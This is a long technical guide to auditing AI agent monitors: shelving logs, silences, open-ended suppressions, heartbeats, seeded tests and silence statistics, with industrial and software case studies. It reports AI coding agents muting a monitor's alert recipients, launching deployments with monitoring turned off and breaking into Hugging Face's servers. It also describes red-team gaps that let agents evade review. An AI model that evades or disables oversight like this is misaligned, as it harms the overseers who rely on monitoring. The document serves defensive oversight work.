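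To join the entries, an analyst first replaces any entry for a group of monitors with a separate entry for each monitor in the group. Without this step, a monitor that one person shelved by name, and another then shelved as part of a group, would appear to have had two unrelated shelvings. The analyst then sorts each monitor's entries by start time. If an entry starts before the previous one ends, or at the same moment, the two become one period that runs to the later end. Otherwise, a new period begins.

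Software can also prevent endless renewals. Rubicon Water's *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List* explains that the maximum shelving time in the company's system counts from the first shelving, even after an extension. With an 8-hour maximum, nobody could extend a shelving that began at 09:00 beyond 17:00.

But someone may be able to let one shelving end and start another a few minutes later. If the engineer in the example left a 5-minute gap each time, the monitor would be live for 100 minutes in just over a week, about 1% of the time. Under a strict joining rule, these would again count as 21 separate shelvings, none longer than 8 hours. An analyst can deal with this by ignoring gaps shorter than a set length when calculating the longest shelving and the number of renewals. The shelved hours should still exclude the gaps, because the monitor was on during them.

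The minimum gap to count depends on how often the monitor checks transcripts. If it checks them in a batch once an hour, it may not run at all during a 50-minute gap, so the analyst should ignore gaps of less than an hour. For a monitor that checks continuously, a minimum of 15 minutes might be enough.

exida treats an alarm that operators commonly shelve as a "bad actor", and requires the plant to find out why and fix it. A high number of renewals is a good way to find such alarms. By the twentieth renewal, the noisy experiment that justified the first one has probably become a permanent feature, and the monitor needs a new threshold or new instructions.

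### What a snapshot finds

People usually summarize a shelving log by the typical length of a shelving, which can be badly misleading. Suppose people shelve monitors 100 times in a month, counting each shelving and its renewals as one. Ninety shelvings last 1 hour each and ten last 100 hours each, for a total of 1,090 hours. The median length is 1 hour and the mean is 10.9 hours. A manager who saw only the median would conclude that people shelve monitors briefly and responsibly.

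An auditor who looks at the shelf at random moments will mostly see long shelvings, because one that lasts 100 hours is 100 times as likely to be there as one that lasts an hour. The ten long ones account for 1,000 of the 1,090 hours, so about 92% of the shelvings the auditor finds are long. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling.

| | Shelvings in the log | Shelvings found in random snapshots |
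|---|---|---|
| Share lasting 100 hours | 10% | 92% |
| Mean length | 10.9 hours | 91.8 hours |

The 91.8 hours comes from weighting each shelving by its length, which gives (90 × 1² + 10 × 100²) / 1,090. The snapshot falls, on average, at the midpoint of each shelving it captures, so the auditor would see monitors that had been off for about 46 hours on average.

Both descriptions are correct, but the snapshot is more relevant to safety. If a monitor is shelved at the moment an agent misbehaves, the shelving is probably one of the long ones. A long shelving also does more damage. If an 8-hour shelving had delayed the alert in OpenAI's replay of its July incident, responders would still have had most of a day before the breach of Hugging Face. A 100-hour shelving that began at the same time would have ended long after the breach.

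Capping the ten long shelvings at 8 hours each would reduce the total from 1,090 hours to 170, or by 84%, provided that nobody renewed them. Abolishing all 90 short shelvings would reduce it by only 90 hours, or 8%.

One snapshot is weak evidence of how much shelving goes on. If an average of 1.5 monitors are shelved at any time and shelvings start independently, about 22% of snapshots would show no shelved monitors. An auditor who visits once a quarter could easily see none by chance.

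### Shelvings that cross the end of the month

Some shelvings begin before the reporting period or are still open when it ends. These tend to be the longest, so leaving them out causes the largest errors. The following example has three shelvings and a 30-day month.

| Shelving | Full length | Hours within the month |
|---|---|---|
| Began 15 days before the month and ended 5 days into it | 480 hours | 120 |
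| Began and ended during the month | 8 hours | 8 |
| Began 10 days before the month ended and is still open | At least 240 hours | 240 |

The analyst counts only the part of each shelving that falls inside the month, which gives the correct total of 368 hours and ensures that every shelved hour appears in exactly one monthly report. Counting only shelvings that both began and ended in the month gives 8 hours. Counting each shelving in full when it ends gives 488 hours, which includes 360 from the previous month and omits the open shelving.

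The longest continuous shelving, by contrast, should be measured from its true start, even if that was months ago. If the alarm is still shelved, the duration should be reported as a minimum, such as "at least 240 hours". Counting only from the start of the month would cap every reported shelving at 30 days.

Leaving out shelvings that are still open can also make shelvings look shorter than they usually are. Suppose that of ten shelvings, six ended after 1 hour, two ended after 30 hours, and two are still open after 4 hours. If the analyst drops the open ones, 2 of the remaining 8 lasted more than an hour, or 25%. Counting all ten, 4 did, or 40%. For larger samples of this kind, analysts can use survival analysis, which medical researchers use for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end.

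### Reporting stale and shelved alarms together

VanCamp wants stale and suppressed alarms reviewed together. To see why, suppose an operator has nine stale alarms and shelves six of them for the rest of an 8-hour shift.

| | Before | During the shelving | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale alarms on the list | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Stale alarms on the shelf | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **9** | **9** |

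The console meets the ISA target of fewer than 5 alarms for up to 8 hours without any repairs. If the site takes its weekly snapshot during that time, the report records the lower count as an improvement. Printing all three rows prevents this.

The middle row should include only shelved alarms that would be stale if they were visible. Many shelved alarms are only an hour old or belong to conditions that have since cleared, so adding all of them to the stale count would overstate the total.

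An alarm's age should run from when its condition began. If the software restarts the clock whenever an alarm is unshelved, an operator who shelves it for 8 hours in every 24 can keep it from ever being counted as stale, since it is never visible for more than 16 hours at a stretch.

With AI monitors, shelving also reduces the stale count more gradually, because it stops new alerts from entering the queue and growing old there. Suppose a queue averages 2.4 stale alerts, half of them from one monitor. If someone shelves that monitor for several weeks, the average will fall towards 1.2 as people work through the old alerts, even if they work no faster than before. A falling stale count is therefore good news only if the shelved share has not risen too.

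### Timed silences in software

Software teams also shelve alarms, but they usually call it silencing. Prometheus is a widely used free program for monitoring computer systems, and its companion program, Alertmanager, controls who gets notified. An engineer mutes alerts by creating a "silence" with a start time, an end time and a set of conditions called matchers. Between those times, Alertmanager sends no notifications for alerts that meet the conditions.

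The record of each silence has most of the information a control room would want. Amazon's documentation for its hosted version, *PutAlertManagerSilences*, lists an identifier, the matchers, the start and end times, the creator and a comment. However, whoever sends the request to create the silence fills in the creator's name, so an auditor would also need the service's access logs to prove who muted a monitor.

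The records also do not last long. Prometheus Alertmanager keeps its data for 120 hours (five days) by default, according to its manual page. In *Alertmanager re-firing emails every 5 days*, Carlton (2023) describes setting the program to wait 30 days before repeating a notification. The emails came back every five days because Alertmanager had by then deleted its record of sending them.

With the default setting, a list of silences exported at the end of the month omits any that expired more than five days earlier. If the 100 shelvings in the earlier example were silences spread evenly over 30 days, the export would contain only about 18 of them. Administrators can keep the data for longer, but if they have also capped the number of silences, expired ones count towards the cap.

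Renewals are hard to follow because extending a silence can change its identifier. Nethesis, an Italian company whose products use Alertmanager, documents that the program creates a new silence with the same matchers and start time, then drops the old one. Zhao (2018), in *Update one active silence would expire it and re-create another silence*, reported similar behaviour in Red Hat's OpenShift platform. If someone creates a silence from 09:00 to 13:00 and extends it at noon to 17:00, the log may show an expired silence from 09:00 to 12:00 and a current one from 09:00 to 17:00. Adding their durations would give 11 hours, so an auditor needs to merge the overlapping periods to get the correct total of 8. Software that edits the existing record would show a single 8-hour silence and no sign of the renewal. An auditor can find out which type of software a developer uses by extending a test silence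 and checking whether its identifier changes.

The end time in a record may also be in the future. Subtracting the start from the end would then count hours that have not happened yet, so the calculation should use the current time as the end instead.

The record of a silence does not list the monitors it affected. Cloudera's *alertmanager_silences metric* documents a running count of silences by state, which can differ from the number of monitors currently shelved because one silence can cover several alerts, as a contributor to the forum thread *Expire silence while alert became resolved* notes. A silence that matches everything labelled "training" could mute 30 monitors but would add only 1 to the count. It would also mute any monitor that someone gave that label the next day. To calculate the shelved share, the auditor has to compare the silences' matchers with the monitor register, the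 approved list of monitors, as it stood at the time.

The same contributor describes a common problem. Someone silences an alert for two weeks during a repair, the repair takes three days, and a new fault in the second week goes unnoticed. The contributor suggests a separate program that flags any silence that has suppressed no alerts for, say, six hours. Engineers would have to lengthen that period for an AI monitor that rarely fires, because six quiet hours would be normal.

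Alertmanager can also lose silences. Red Hat's *Update docs to explain persistence of silences* warns that they disappear if all running copies of Alertmanager restart at once without persistent storage. The monitors then start alerting again, which is safe but annoying, and the evidence that anyone had muted them is lost.

A developer can avoid most of these gaps by copying the list of silences to separate storage every day. With the default settings, a daily copy will normally catch each silence before Alertmanager deletes it. It could still miss a change if someone edited the same silence twice between copies, so it is better to log every request to create, extend or end a silence as it happens. The developer can also use the log to enforce a time limit, which the software lacks. Grafana Labs' monitoring software has similar silences with no maximum duration, so a team that wants exida's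 one-shift rule has to check for longer silences itself.

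## Finding suppressions that never expire

A shelving log records only mutes made with the shelving function. If an engineer instead raises a monitor's threshold until it almost never fires, the change won't appear in the log, and no timer will undo it. To find mutes like this, an auditor has to search the monitors' settings.

### Where an open-ended mute can sit

| Setting | Example | Record it leaves |
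|---|---|---|
| Out-of-service flag | A team takes a monitor offline to rewrite its instructions and never restores it | A status, usually with a name and a date |
| Automatic suppression rule | A rule mutes jobs labelled "test", and a job keeps the label after it goes into regular use | The text of the rule and the label on the job |
| Raised threshold | An engineer raises the alarm score from 80 to 99 during a noisy week | The new number, with the old one only in the change history |
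| Exclusion list | A monitor skips a particular tool or folder of code | A line in a list, perhaps with a comment |
| Disabled rule | Someone turns off one of the checks that a monitor runs | The status of the check, or nothing if they deleted it |
| Missing recipient | Alarms go to an empty list or a deleted channel | An empty field, or failed deliveries in the messaging log |

Out-of-service flags are the easiest to find, because control systems can log them. Emerson's *Suppressing Plant Alarms* lists an alarm suppression log among the features of Ovation, the company's control system for power and water plants. A raised threshold is much harder to spot, because the monitor's status is still "on" and a setting of 99 looks odd only to someone who knows it used to be 80.

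The date on an automatic rule can mislead an auditor because it shows when somebody wrote the rule. The rule may have been harmless for two years before the "test" job went into regular use, and the auditor needs the later date. Exclusion lists can also mute more over time without anyone editing them, since an entry that excludes a folder covers every file added to it later.

Some monitoring software looks for these problems automatically. *Monitor Quality*, a help page for the commercial monitoring service Datadog, describes a screen that flags monitors with no recipients or with misconfigured notification channels. Neither check would find a working channel that nobody reads. The screen also flags monitors that have been fully or partly muted for more than 60 days, which is 180 times the one-shift limit that exida recommends for shelving. An auditor can find an open-ended mute on its first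 day by checking for a missing end date.

None of the checks on Datadog's page looks for raised thresholds, exclusions or disabled rules. One flags monitors that alert too often, so an engineer could clear that warning by raising the threshold.

Datadog's *Clean up monitor clutter* advises customers to replace long mutes with schedules that end. It warns that some monitors are muted for a good reason, but it also supplies a script that deletes every monitor on the exported list. Deleting a muted monitor silences it permanently and removes it from all later exports. An auditor would then find the loss only by checking a separate list of the monitors that should exist.

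### Comparing the live settings with the register

The monitor register is that list. Industrial plants keep a similar one, and EEMUA's 2024 guide has a section on the alarm database. With a register, an auditor can work in four steps.

1. Export the settings from the running systems, including each monitor's status, thresholds, exclusions and recipients, and all the suppression rules. The files in which engineers store their configuration are not enough, because someone may have changed the running system by hand.
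2. Match each monitor to its register entry by a permanent identifier, since teams rename monitors.
3. List every difference. Some monitors will appear only in the register because somebody deleted them, and others only in the export because nobody registered them.
4. Find the age, owner, reason and approval for each difference.

The result might look like this.

| Difference | Age | Owner | Reason | Approved | End date |
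|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A is out of service | 210 days | An engineer who has left | Rewriting its instructions | Yes | None |
| Monitor B's threshold is 99 instead of 80 | 95 days | Training team | Load test | No | 77 days ago |
| Monitor C skips one job type | 400 days | Security team | Known false alarms | Yes | None |
| Monitor D has no recipient | At least 60 days | Nobody | None recorded | No | None |
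| One of monitor E's checks is off | 12 days | Evaluation team | Replacement on trial | Yes | In 14 days |

Old exports can narrow down a suppression's age when the change history is missing. If monitor D had a recipient in the March export but not in April's, the recipient disappeared between those dates. If the oldest export shows no recipient, the auditor can give only a minimum age, such as "at least 60 days". Monitor D may have lost its recipient by accident, such as when an administrator closed a former employee's account, but it still belongs in the table because it needs a new recipient.

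The auditor should check the recorded owner against the staff directory, because a name stays in the record after the person leaves. The auditor should also compare what was approved with what the live entry suppresses. If a manager approved an exclusion for one job type and the live entry excludes all jobs on the same server, the approval does not cover the suppression.

The comparison finds only differences between the live settings and the register. If someone mutes a monitor and edits the register to match, no difference appears, so changes to the register need their own approval and history. As with shelving, the monitored agents should not be able to edit the settings or the register. A developer that creates its first register by copying the live settings runs a similar risk, because every existing mute becomes approved, so someone has to review that first version line by line.

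### Four counts

The completed table of differences supplies four measures.

| Count | What it includes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | Suppressions with neither an end date nor a review date | A, C, D |
| Past expiry | Suppressions still in force after their end date or review date | B |
| No current owner | Suppressions whose owner has left or changed jobs, or that never had one | A, D |
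| Unapproved | Suppressions that nobody with authority approved, or that go beyond the approval | B, D |

A suppression can outlast its end date only if nothing enforces the date, so a silence that software ends automatically will never add to the second count. The engineer who raised monitor B's threshold wrote the end date in a ticket, but nothing was set up to lower the threshold on that date.

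The four counts add up to 8, but only four monitors have a problem, because A, B and D each fall into more than one category. A report should therefore also give the number of suppressions with at least one problem. It should give the age of the oldest too, for the same reason as with stale alarms.

Zero is a reasonable target for unapproved suppressions, because an approver can approve a legitimate one on the day it turns up. However, a manager can reach zero by approving everything. The report should show how many requests the approvers refused or narrowed, since an approver who accepted 40 out of 40 requests may not have read them.

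Suppressions without an expiry tend to accumulate even when nobody is careless. If a team adds three a month and removes one, it will have 48 more after two years.

### What programmers' suppressions show

No published study appears to cover open-ended suppressions in AI monitors or industrial plants. The best evidence comes from programming, where tools called static analysers read source code and warn about probable mistakes. Programmers can silence a warning by adding a comment to the code, which has no end date. Because software projects keep every past version of their code, researchers can see when someone added each suppression and what it hides now.

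In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a static analyser on the newest version of each of ten popular Python projects and matched every suppression to any warnings it hid. Of 1,873 suppressions, 952 (50.8%) hid no warnings.

That share ranged from 3 of 104 suppressions in one project to 136 of 138 in another, with a median of about 55%. Ninety-nine of the 952 hid nothing because the analyser's developers had renamed a warning and the projects still used the old name. Without those, the share would still be 48%. A fleet of AI monitors could have the same problem if a team renamed a monitor and left the old name in its suppression rules.

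The number of suppressions generally rose as the projects developed. Those that programmers removed had usually lasted less than a year, while some that remained were more than eight years old. In 9 of 23 changes that removed suppressions, programmers did so incidentally while making a larger change for another purpose. In 8, they removed a suppression because it had become useless.

A suppression that hides nothing now can start hiding warnings again. Hu and colleagues looked for suppressions that hid more warnings in a later version of the code than in an earlier one, and found 59 cases among 1,537 suppression histories. Six of these had hidden nothing at some point. In one case, a comment at the top of a file hid three warnings at first and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the program. In 36 of the 59 cases, the edit that led to the extra hidden warnings was made by someone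 other than the person who had added the suppression. The two edits were about 230 days apart on average.

This is good evidence that open-ended suppressions outlive their purpose, but weaker evidence that they do much harm. The 59 cases are under 4% of the histories. Across the study's larger set of 46 Python projects, 35.5% of suppressions concerned conventions such as naming and style, and only 0.5% concerned security. A suppressed naming warning matters far less than a suppressed alarm about an agent leaving its sandbox.

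Unused suppressions are also easier to identify in code than in AI monitoring. An analyser can recheck a whole project in one run, so a suppression that hides nothing in that run is unused. When an AI monitor rarely fires, a quiet period is weak evidence that a suppression is unused, as with timed silences, so the auditor would have to rerun the monitor on stored transcripts, including some that should trigger it.

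Software can do part of this work by tracking what each suppression blocks. Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, replied to a proposal for the Java compiler to record each time a suppression blocked a warning and then report the suppressions that had blocked none. Pylint, the analyser in the Python projects, already has a similar option, but it is off by default. An AI developer could have its alerting software keep the same record for every suppression rule and exclusion.

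### The inhibited alarms on Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes two long-standing suppressions on board.

The first concerned gas alarms. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew routinely set some gas detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake people at night. In this mode, a detector still reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. Beahm's *Transocean Electrician* reports that Williams had discovered the setting about a year before testifying. An account from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that he reported it to supervisors, who replied that the orders were to keep it that way.

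Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed this. In a statement that Fox News quoted, it denied that the arrangement was an oversight or a convenience, and said that a person controlled the general alarm, the siren for the whole rig. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, which had found no inhibited detectors except those being serviced.

Both accounts could be true. The inspection report described the detectors, whereas Williams, in testimony reported by Fox News, described the general alarm. The Republic of the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, found that the system could sound the general alarm automatically but that the rig did not use this function, so someone had to set off the siren by hand. An inspector could therefore have found every detector working even though none of them could trigger the siren.

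The inhibited alarms may not have made the disaster worse. The bridge crew received several gas alarms on the control panel but did not shut down the engines, which may have ignited the gas. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the bridge crew had no training or procedures for deciding when to do so. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) notes that two explosions had occurred before the bridge crew sounded the general alarm. An automatic siren might have warned the rest of the crew sooner, but the people who could have shut down the engines already knew about the gas. The Coast Guard's summary says that a number of gas detectors were bypassed or inoperable, but a later conclusion says only that they may have been.

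The second suppression disabled an automatic shutdown. Air pressure kept gas out of an electrical panel near the drill floor, and the system was supposed to cut the panel's power if the pressure dropped. The crew had bypassed the shutdown because it triggered unnecessarily. A crew member had told the chief electrician that the bypass had been in place for five years and that the company's other rigs did the same. This is second-hand testimony, but the bypass's age alone would have put it at the top of an auditor's list.

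People can miss a suppression even when a panel displays it. In September 2009, auditors visiting the rig for BP found a fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin showing an active override among several faults. The driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about the faults.

The rig had a better safeguard for tests and maintenance. According to the Republic of the Marshall Islands, a key-operated switch suppressed all audible and visual alarms, and the control system raised a recurring alarm for as long as the switch stayed on. A developer could copy this by having every muted monitor send a daily reminder to its owner and the response team.

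### Comparing detections with deliveries

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents working inside the company had stopped a monitor's alerts from reaching people while the monitor kept recording its findings.

A dashboard of detections would have looked normal throughout. To catch this kind of mute, an auditor has to compare the detections a monitor recorded with the alarms people received. The delivery records should come from the paging or messaging system, because the monitor's log shows at most that it tried to send an alarm.

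The auditor should match each detection to its alarm instead of comparing totals. Suppose a monitor records 20 detections that each require an alarm, and the paging system shows 20 alarms from that monitor. If ten detections triggered two alarms each and the other ten triggered none, the totals agree although half the detections reached nobody. Each detection therefore needs an identifier that also appears in its alarm. Before investigating the unmatched detections, the auditor can set aside any whose alarms were held back by an approved suppression.

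This comparison finds missing recipients, suppression rules that block notifications, and out-of-service monitors that are still running in the background. It misses raised thresholds, exclusions and disabled checks, because those prevent the monitor from recording a detection. The auditor still needs the comparison with the register to find these changes.

The two comparisons also need different schedules. A suppression that lasts for a single job can begin and end between two monthly exports of the settings. The undelivered detections remain in the log, so a daily comparison of detections with deliveries would find them the next morning. An automated version of the daily comparison could raise an alarm whenever a serious detection has no matching delivery after, say, ten minutes.

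### When a permanent suppression is right

Some suppressions should never expire, and programming research suggests these may be the majority. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) collected suppressions from 1,425 Java projects that used one of two related analysers. They examined samples of 368 suppressions from configuration files and 340 from code comments, and judged why the programmers had added them.

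| Judgement | Configuration files | Comments in code |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was wrong | 5% | 4% |
| The warning was right, but fixing the problem could wait | 27% | 34% |
| The warning matched its description, but the code needed no change | 68% | 61% |

On these figures, roughly 70% of the suppressions could reasonably stay for as long as the code did. The researchers inferred the reasons from the code without asking the programmers, although two of them classified each case independently and agreed 84% to 91% of the time. Hu and colleagues, who used programmers' explanations for part of their sample, attributed 34% of cases to false alarms. The results differ partly because of how the categories were defined. Liargkovas and colleagues put warnings caused by a mistaken assumption in the analyser in the third row.

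Similar arguments applied to some of the settings on Deepwater Horizon. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the shipping news site gCaptain, points out that a welding shop produces smoke and that a detector may mistake shower steam for smoke. It makes sense for such a detector to alert the bridge without waking the whole crew. The U.S. Coast Guard itself preferred a manual general alarm, so that the crew on watch could investigate first.

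If every suppression had to expire, engineers would spend time renewing the sensible ones and would probably start renewing all of them without looking. But suppressions that never expire are still worth checking, because in about 30% of the sampled cases the warning was right and someone had put off the repair. These suppressions look the same in the settings as ones that should stay.

A developer can deal with both by treating a permanent suppression as a change to the monitor's design. Someone with authority approves it, and the register records its exact scope, reason, owner and review date. When the review date passes, the alarms do not return as they would after an expiry date, but the suppression counts as past expiry until someone reviews it. For monitors that watch for the most serious behaviour, automatic return is safer, because a missed review would do much more harm than some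 false alarms.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended much the same for drilling rigs. A senior officer would have to approve any inhibited alarm, the rig's three most senior managers would periodically review the status of all alarms, and outside inspectors would check that they had done so.

A permanent suppression can also have a fallback. An international rule allows a ship's general alarm to sound automatically if nobody acknowledges a fire alarm within about two minutes, according to a Coast Guard manual quoted by the Republic of the Marshall Islands. False alarms that the bridge handles promptly don't wake the crew, but an unanswered alarm does. An AI developer could likewise send a noisy monitor's alerts only to the team that owns it, and page the central response team if nobody acknowledges an alert within an hour.

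Once an approved exclusion is in the register, it no longer appears as a difference in the audit. The register must therefore also stop listing the excluded activity as covered by the monitor. Otherwise the developer will count the activity as monitored after agreeing not to monitor it.

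## Finding monitors that have gone quiet by themselves

A monitor can stop raising alarms even when its settings match the register. The program that runs it may crash, its supply of transcripts may stop, or the credential that lets it read them may expire. Engineers may also change the transcript format, so that the monitor looks for an agent's actions in a field that is now empty and finds nothing wrong. A list of suppressions won't include these failures, because nobody muted the monitor.

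### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax, an American company that compiles people's credit histories, had a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token that authenticates servers and systems, to read encrypted traffic. The certificate expired and nobody replaced it. Encrypted traffic then passed through uninspected, according to *Data Protection*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

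On May 13, 2017, attackers broke in through the Equifax website where people disputed errors in their credit reports. They hid their commands in encrypted connections and ran about 9,000 database queries over 76 days. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), they found unencrypted personal data 265 times. On July 29, a network administrator doing routine equipment checks discovered that an expired certificate had stopped the inspection of encrypted traffic, and renewed it. When inspection resumed, the administrator saw signs of an intrusion, and Equifax took the website offline the next day.

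The official reports differ on how long the device had not been working. GAO puts the expiry about 10 months before the breach, so the outage lasted a little over a year in total. The House Oversight Committee gives 19 months. Either way, the device had been failing for many months when the attackers arrived. Signs of the attack were visible once inspection resumed, so a working device would probably have revealed it much sooner.

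Other monitoring had lapsed in the same way. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) lists more than 300 expired certificates, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Tech Monitor, concluded that 67 of Equifax's web applications could not have produced intrusion alerts for almost two years. He advised that a company receiving no such alerts needs a process for noticing their absence.

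Credential expiry should be the easiest silent failure to prevent, because the date is known in advance. The monitor register can list every credential a monitor depends on, and software can warn the owner a month before each one expires. Crashes and format changes happen without warning, so the developer has to test for them.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A separate program listens for these messages and raises an alarm when they stop. The listener should run on different servers from the monitor, since a power cut that stopped both would produce no alarm. A second listener can watch the first.

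The number of consecutive missed heartbeats that triggers an alarm affects both how often false alarms occur and how quickly a crash is detected. Suppose 200 monitors each send a heartbeat every five minutes, or 57,600 a day in total, and the network loses 1% of them at random. If two consecutive misses trigger an alarm, the system will raise about six false alarms a day. If it takes three, the chance of a false alarm is about one in a million for each sequence, so one occurs about every 17 days, and the listener detects a real crash within 10 to 15 minutes.

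Engineers often send heartbeats from a timer that runs beside the monitor, but the timer can keep going after the monitor has stopped working. It is better for the monitor to send a heartbeat only after it finishes a batch of transcripts. If there are no transcripts to check, it should send a different message, because a long run of these messages may mean that the feed has stopped.

A heartbeat would probably not have helped Equifax. According to GAO, the inspection device was still passing traffic and had lost only its ability to read encrypted traffic.

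### Counting what the monitor reads

A developer can find that kind of failure by comparing the number of items its systems produce with the number the monitor reads. The following example uses transcript counts from one day.

| Job type | Produced | Received by the monitor | Read successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Web research | 9,700 | 9,700 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 300 | 0 | 0 |
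| **Total** | **100,000** | **99,700** | **90,000** |

The monitor received 99.7% of the transcripts but checked nothing in two of the three job types. The feed from the evaluations had stopped, and the web research transcripts arrived in a new format in which the monitor found no actions. The counts therefore have to be separate for each job type, and the last column should include only transcripts from which the monitor extracted some content and reached a verdict. Some software records "no problem found" by default when the checking model times out, and the count should treat that as a failure.

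The first column must come from a source independent of the monitor's feed, such as the servers' own record of model use. Otherwise a job that never joined the feed will be missing from both sides of the comparison. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several cases of an agent launching a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The company still monitored the agents, but not the deployments they launched. A count based on the feed would have missed those deployments.

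OpenAI's monitors also missed some traffic in a category they were meant to cover. Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, tested the company's internal monitoring for three weeks from July 21, 2026. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. However, Diario TI reports a further finding that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The system did not review "compaction" events, in which software condenses a long conversation so that the agent can continue. If both figures are right, the monitor read about 89% of the traffic.

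The testers also found that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could delay its review indefinitely. Counting the agent's actions as they happen would reveal this, provided that the report also gives the age of the oldest action still waiting for review, but counting finished conversations would not. OpenAI has since fixed most of the flaws the testers found, and one repair was still under way at the end of October.

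### Seeded tests

A seeded test shows whether an alarm reaches a person, which heartbeats and item counts do not. The developer plants a case that should trigger an alarm, then records whether a person received the alarm and how long it took. When OpenAI's agents emptied the recipient lists of a monitor that went on recording findings, heartbeats and item counts could both have come back normal.

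The planted case has to enter the monitoring pipeline at the same point as real activity. A button that sends a test page checks only the last step. A written transcript placed in the reviewer model's queue skips any earlier activation probes, because those read the monitored model's internal activity. To test the probes as well, the developer must run the transcript through the monitored model.

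| Failure | Heartbeat | Item count | Seeded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor crashes | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| The feed stops | Misses it, unless idle messages count | Finds it | Finds it |
| The monitor can no longer read one format | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the planted case uses that format |
| The feed loses 10% of items at random | Misses it | Finds it | Usually misses it |
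| Alarms go to an empty list | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

If a feed were losing 10% of items at random, a test that plants one case a day would still have a 48% chance (0.9^7) of passing every day for a week. If the missing items were all compaction events and no planted case included one, the test would pass indefinitely. Equifax could likewise have passed a test that used unencrypted traffic.

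Real alarms also test the route. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that responders to the September 2026 breach could investigate while the training run was still going. This is good evidence that the route from frontier training to a responder worked that day. Other traffic has different paging rules, so it needs its own test.

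### How long a silence is suspicious

Between tests, a developer can learn something from how long a monitor has gone without an alarm. If a healthy monitor fires at random *r* times a day on average, the chance that it stays silent for *t* days is

P(silence) = e^(−*rt*)

A monitor that averages 0.5 alarms a day has about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of raising none in six days. A monitor that raises alarms less often must be silent for longer before its silence is equally suspicious.

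| Average for a healthy monitor | Silence with a 5% probability | Silence with a 0.1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 alarms a day | 14 hours | 33 hours |
| 0.5 a day | 6 days | 14 days |
| 1 a month | 3 months | 7 months |
| 1 a year | 3 years | 7 years |

The 5% is the chance that a healthy monitor would be this quiet. The chance that a quiet monitor is broken also depends on how often monitors break. Suppose 1 in 100 monitors has been broken throughout the period. Of the monitors that average 0.5 alarms a day and have been silent for six days, about 17% are broken, because healthy monitors are so much more common that they account for most of the silences. Of those silent for 14 days, about 92% are broken. For a monitor that fires once a year, six silent days raise the probability that it is broken only from 1% to 1.02%, so the silence is almost no evidence of a fault.

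In a fleet of 200 healthy monitors, a 5% limit would flag about 10 at any moment. The 0.1% limit would reduce that to 0.2, so it is more practical for an automatic warning. A person already looking at one particular monitor can use the 5% limit.

The formula also assumes that alarms come independently and at a steady rate, but many don't. If a monitor fires three times in quick succession about once every six days, it still averages 0.5 alarms a day, but the chance of six silent days is about 37%. Counting each burst as one alarm corrects this. Holidays cause a similar error, which the developer can avoid by measuring silence in transcripts instead of days. At 1,000 transcripts a day, six days of silence would become 6,000 transcripts without an alarm.

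When a monitor rarely fires, its intermediate results may be more informative than its alarms. A reviewer model that scores every transcript from 0 to 100 might raise one alarm a year but give a score above 30 several times a day. If those middling scores stop, something has probably changed. However, continued middling scores wouldn't show that the monitor could give a score as high as 95.

### Five months without a top-level alert

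A monitor's silence can provide useful but limited evidence, as an example OpenAI described in March 2026 shows. The monitor covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and had gone about five months without an alert at the highest severity.

If the monitor was able to recognize such cases, the absence of top-level alerts limits how common they could have been. The silence formula gives a 5% probability of no alerts when 3 are expected, so the data are compatible with up to about 3 top-level alerts in five months, or one every 50 days. If the monitor would have caught only half of the cases, the limit doubles to about 6 cases, or one every 25 days. If it could not give the highest rating at all, the absence of alerts sets no limit.

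OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, which suggests that it worked. But employees tend to report behaviour that is easy to notice, and none of these cases tested the highest level. That level matters most because, as Help Net Security reports of the system in October, only it paged the security team immediately. A monitor that consistently rated grave cases one level too low would have paged nobody and produced the same five months of zeros.

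The developer can check this by planting cases that clearly deserve the top rating and seeing whether the page arrives. They need to write down the expected severity before each test, because a monitor that reports a planted escape as a routine alert has failed.

The zero also applied only to the traffic the monitor watched. Even a perfect record on coding traffic would have given no information about the unmonitored evaluation from which agents broke into Hugging Face's servers four months later.

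### What sixty successes prove

Suppose a developer plants 60 cases and all 60 alarms arrive. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^60, which equals 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tests. A single failure among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

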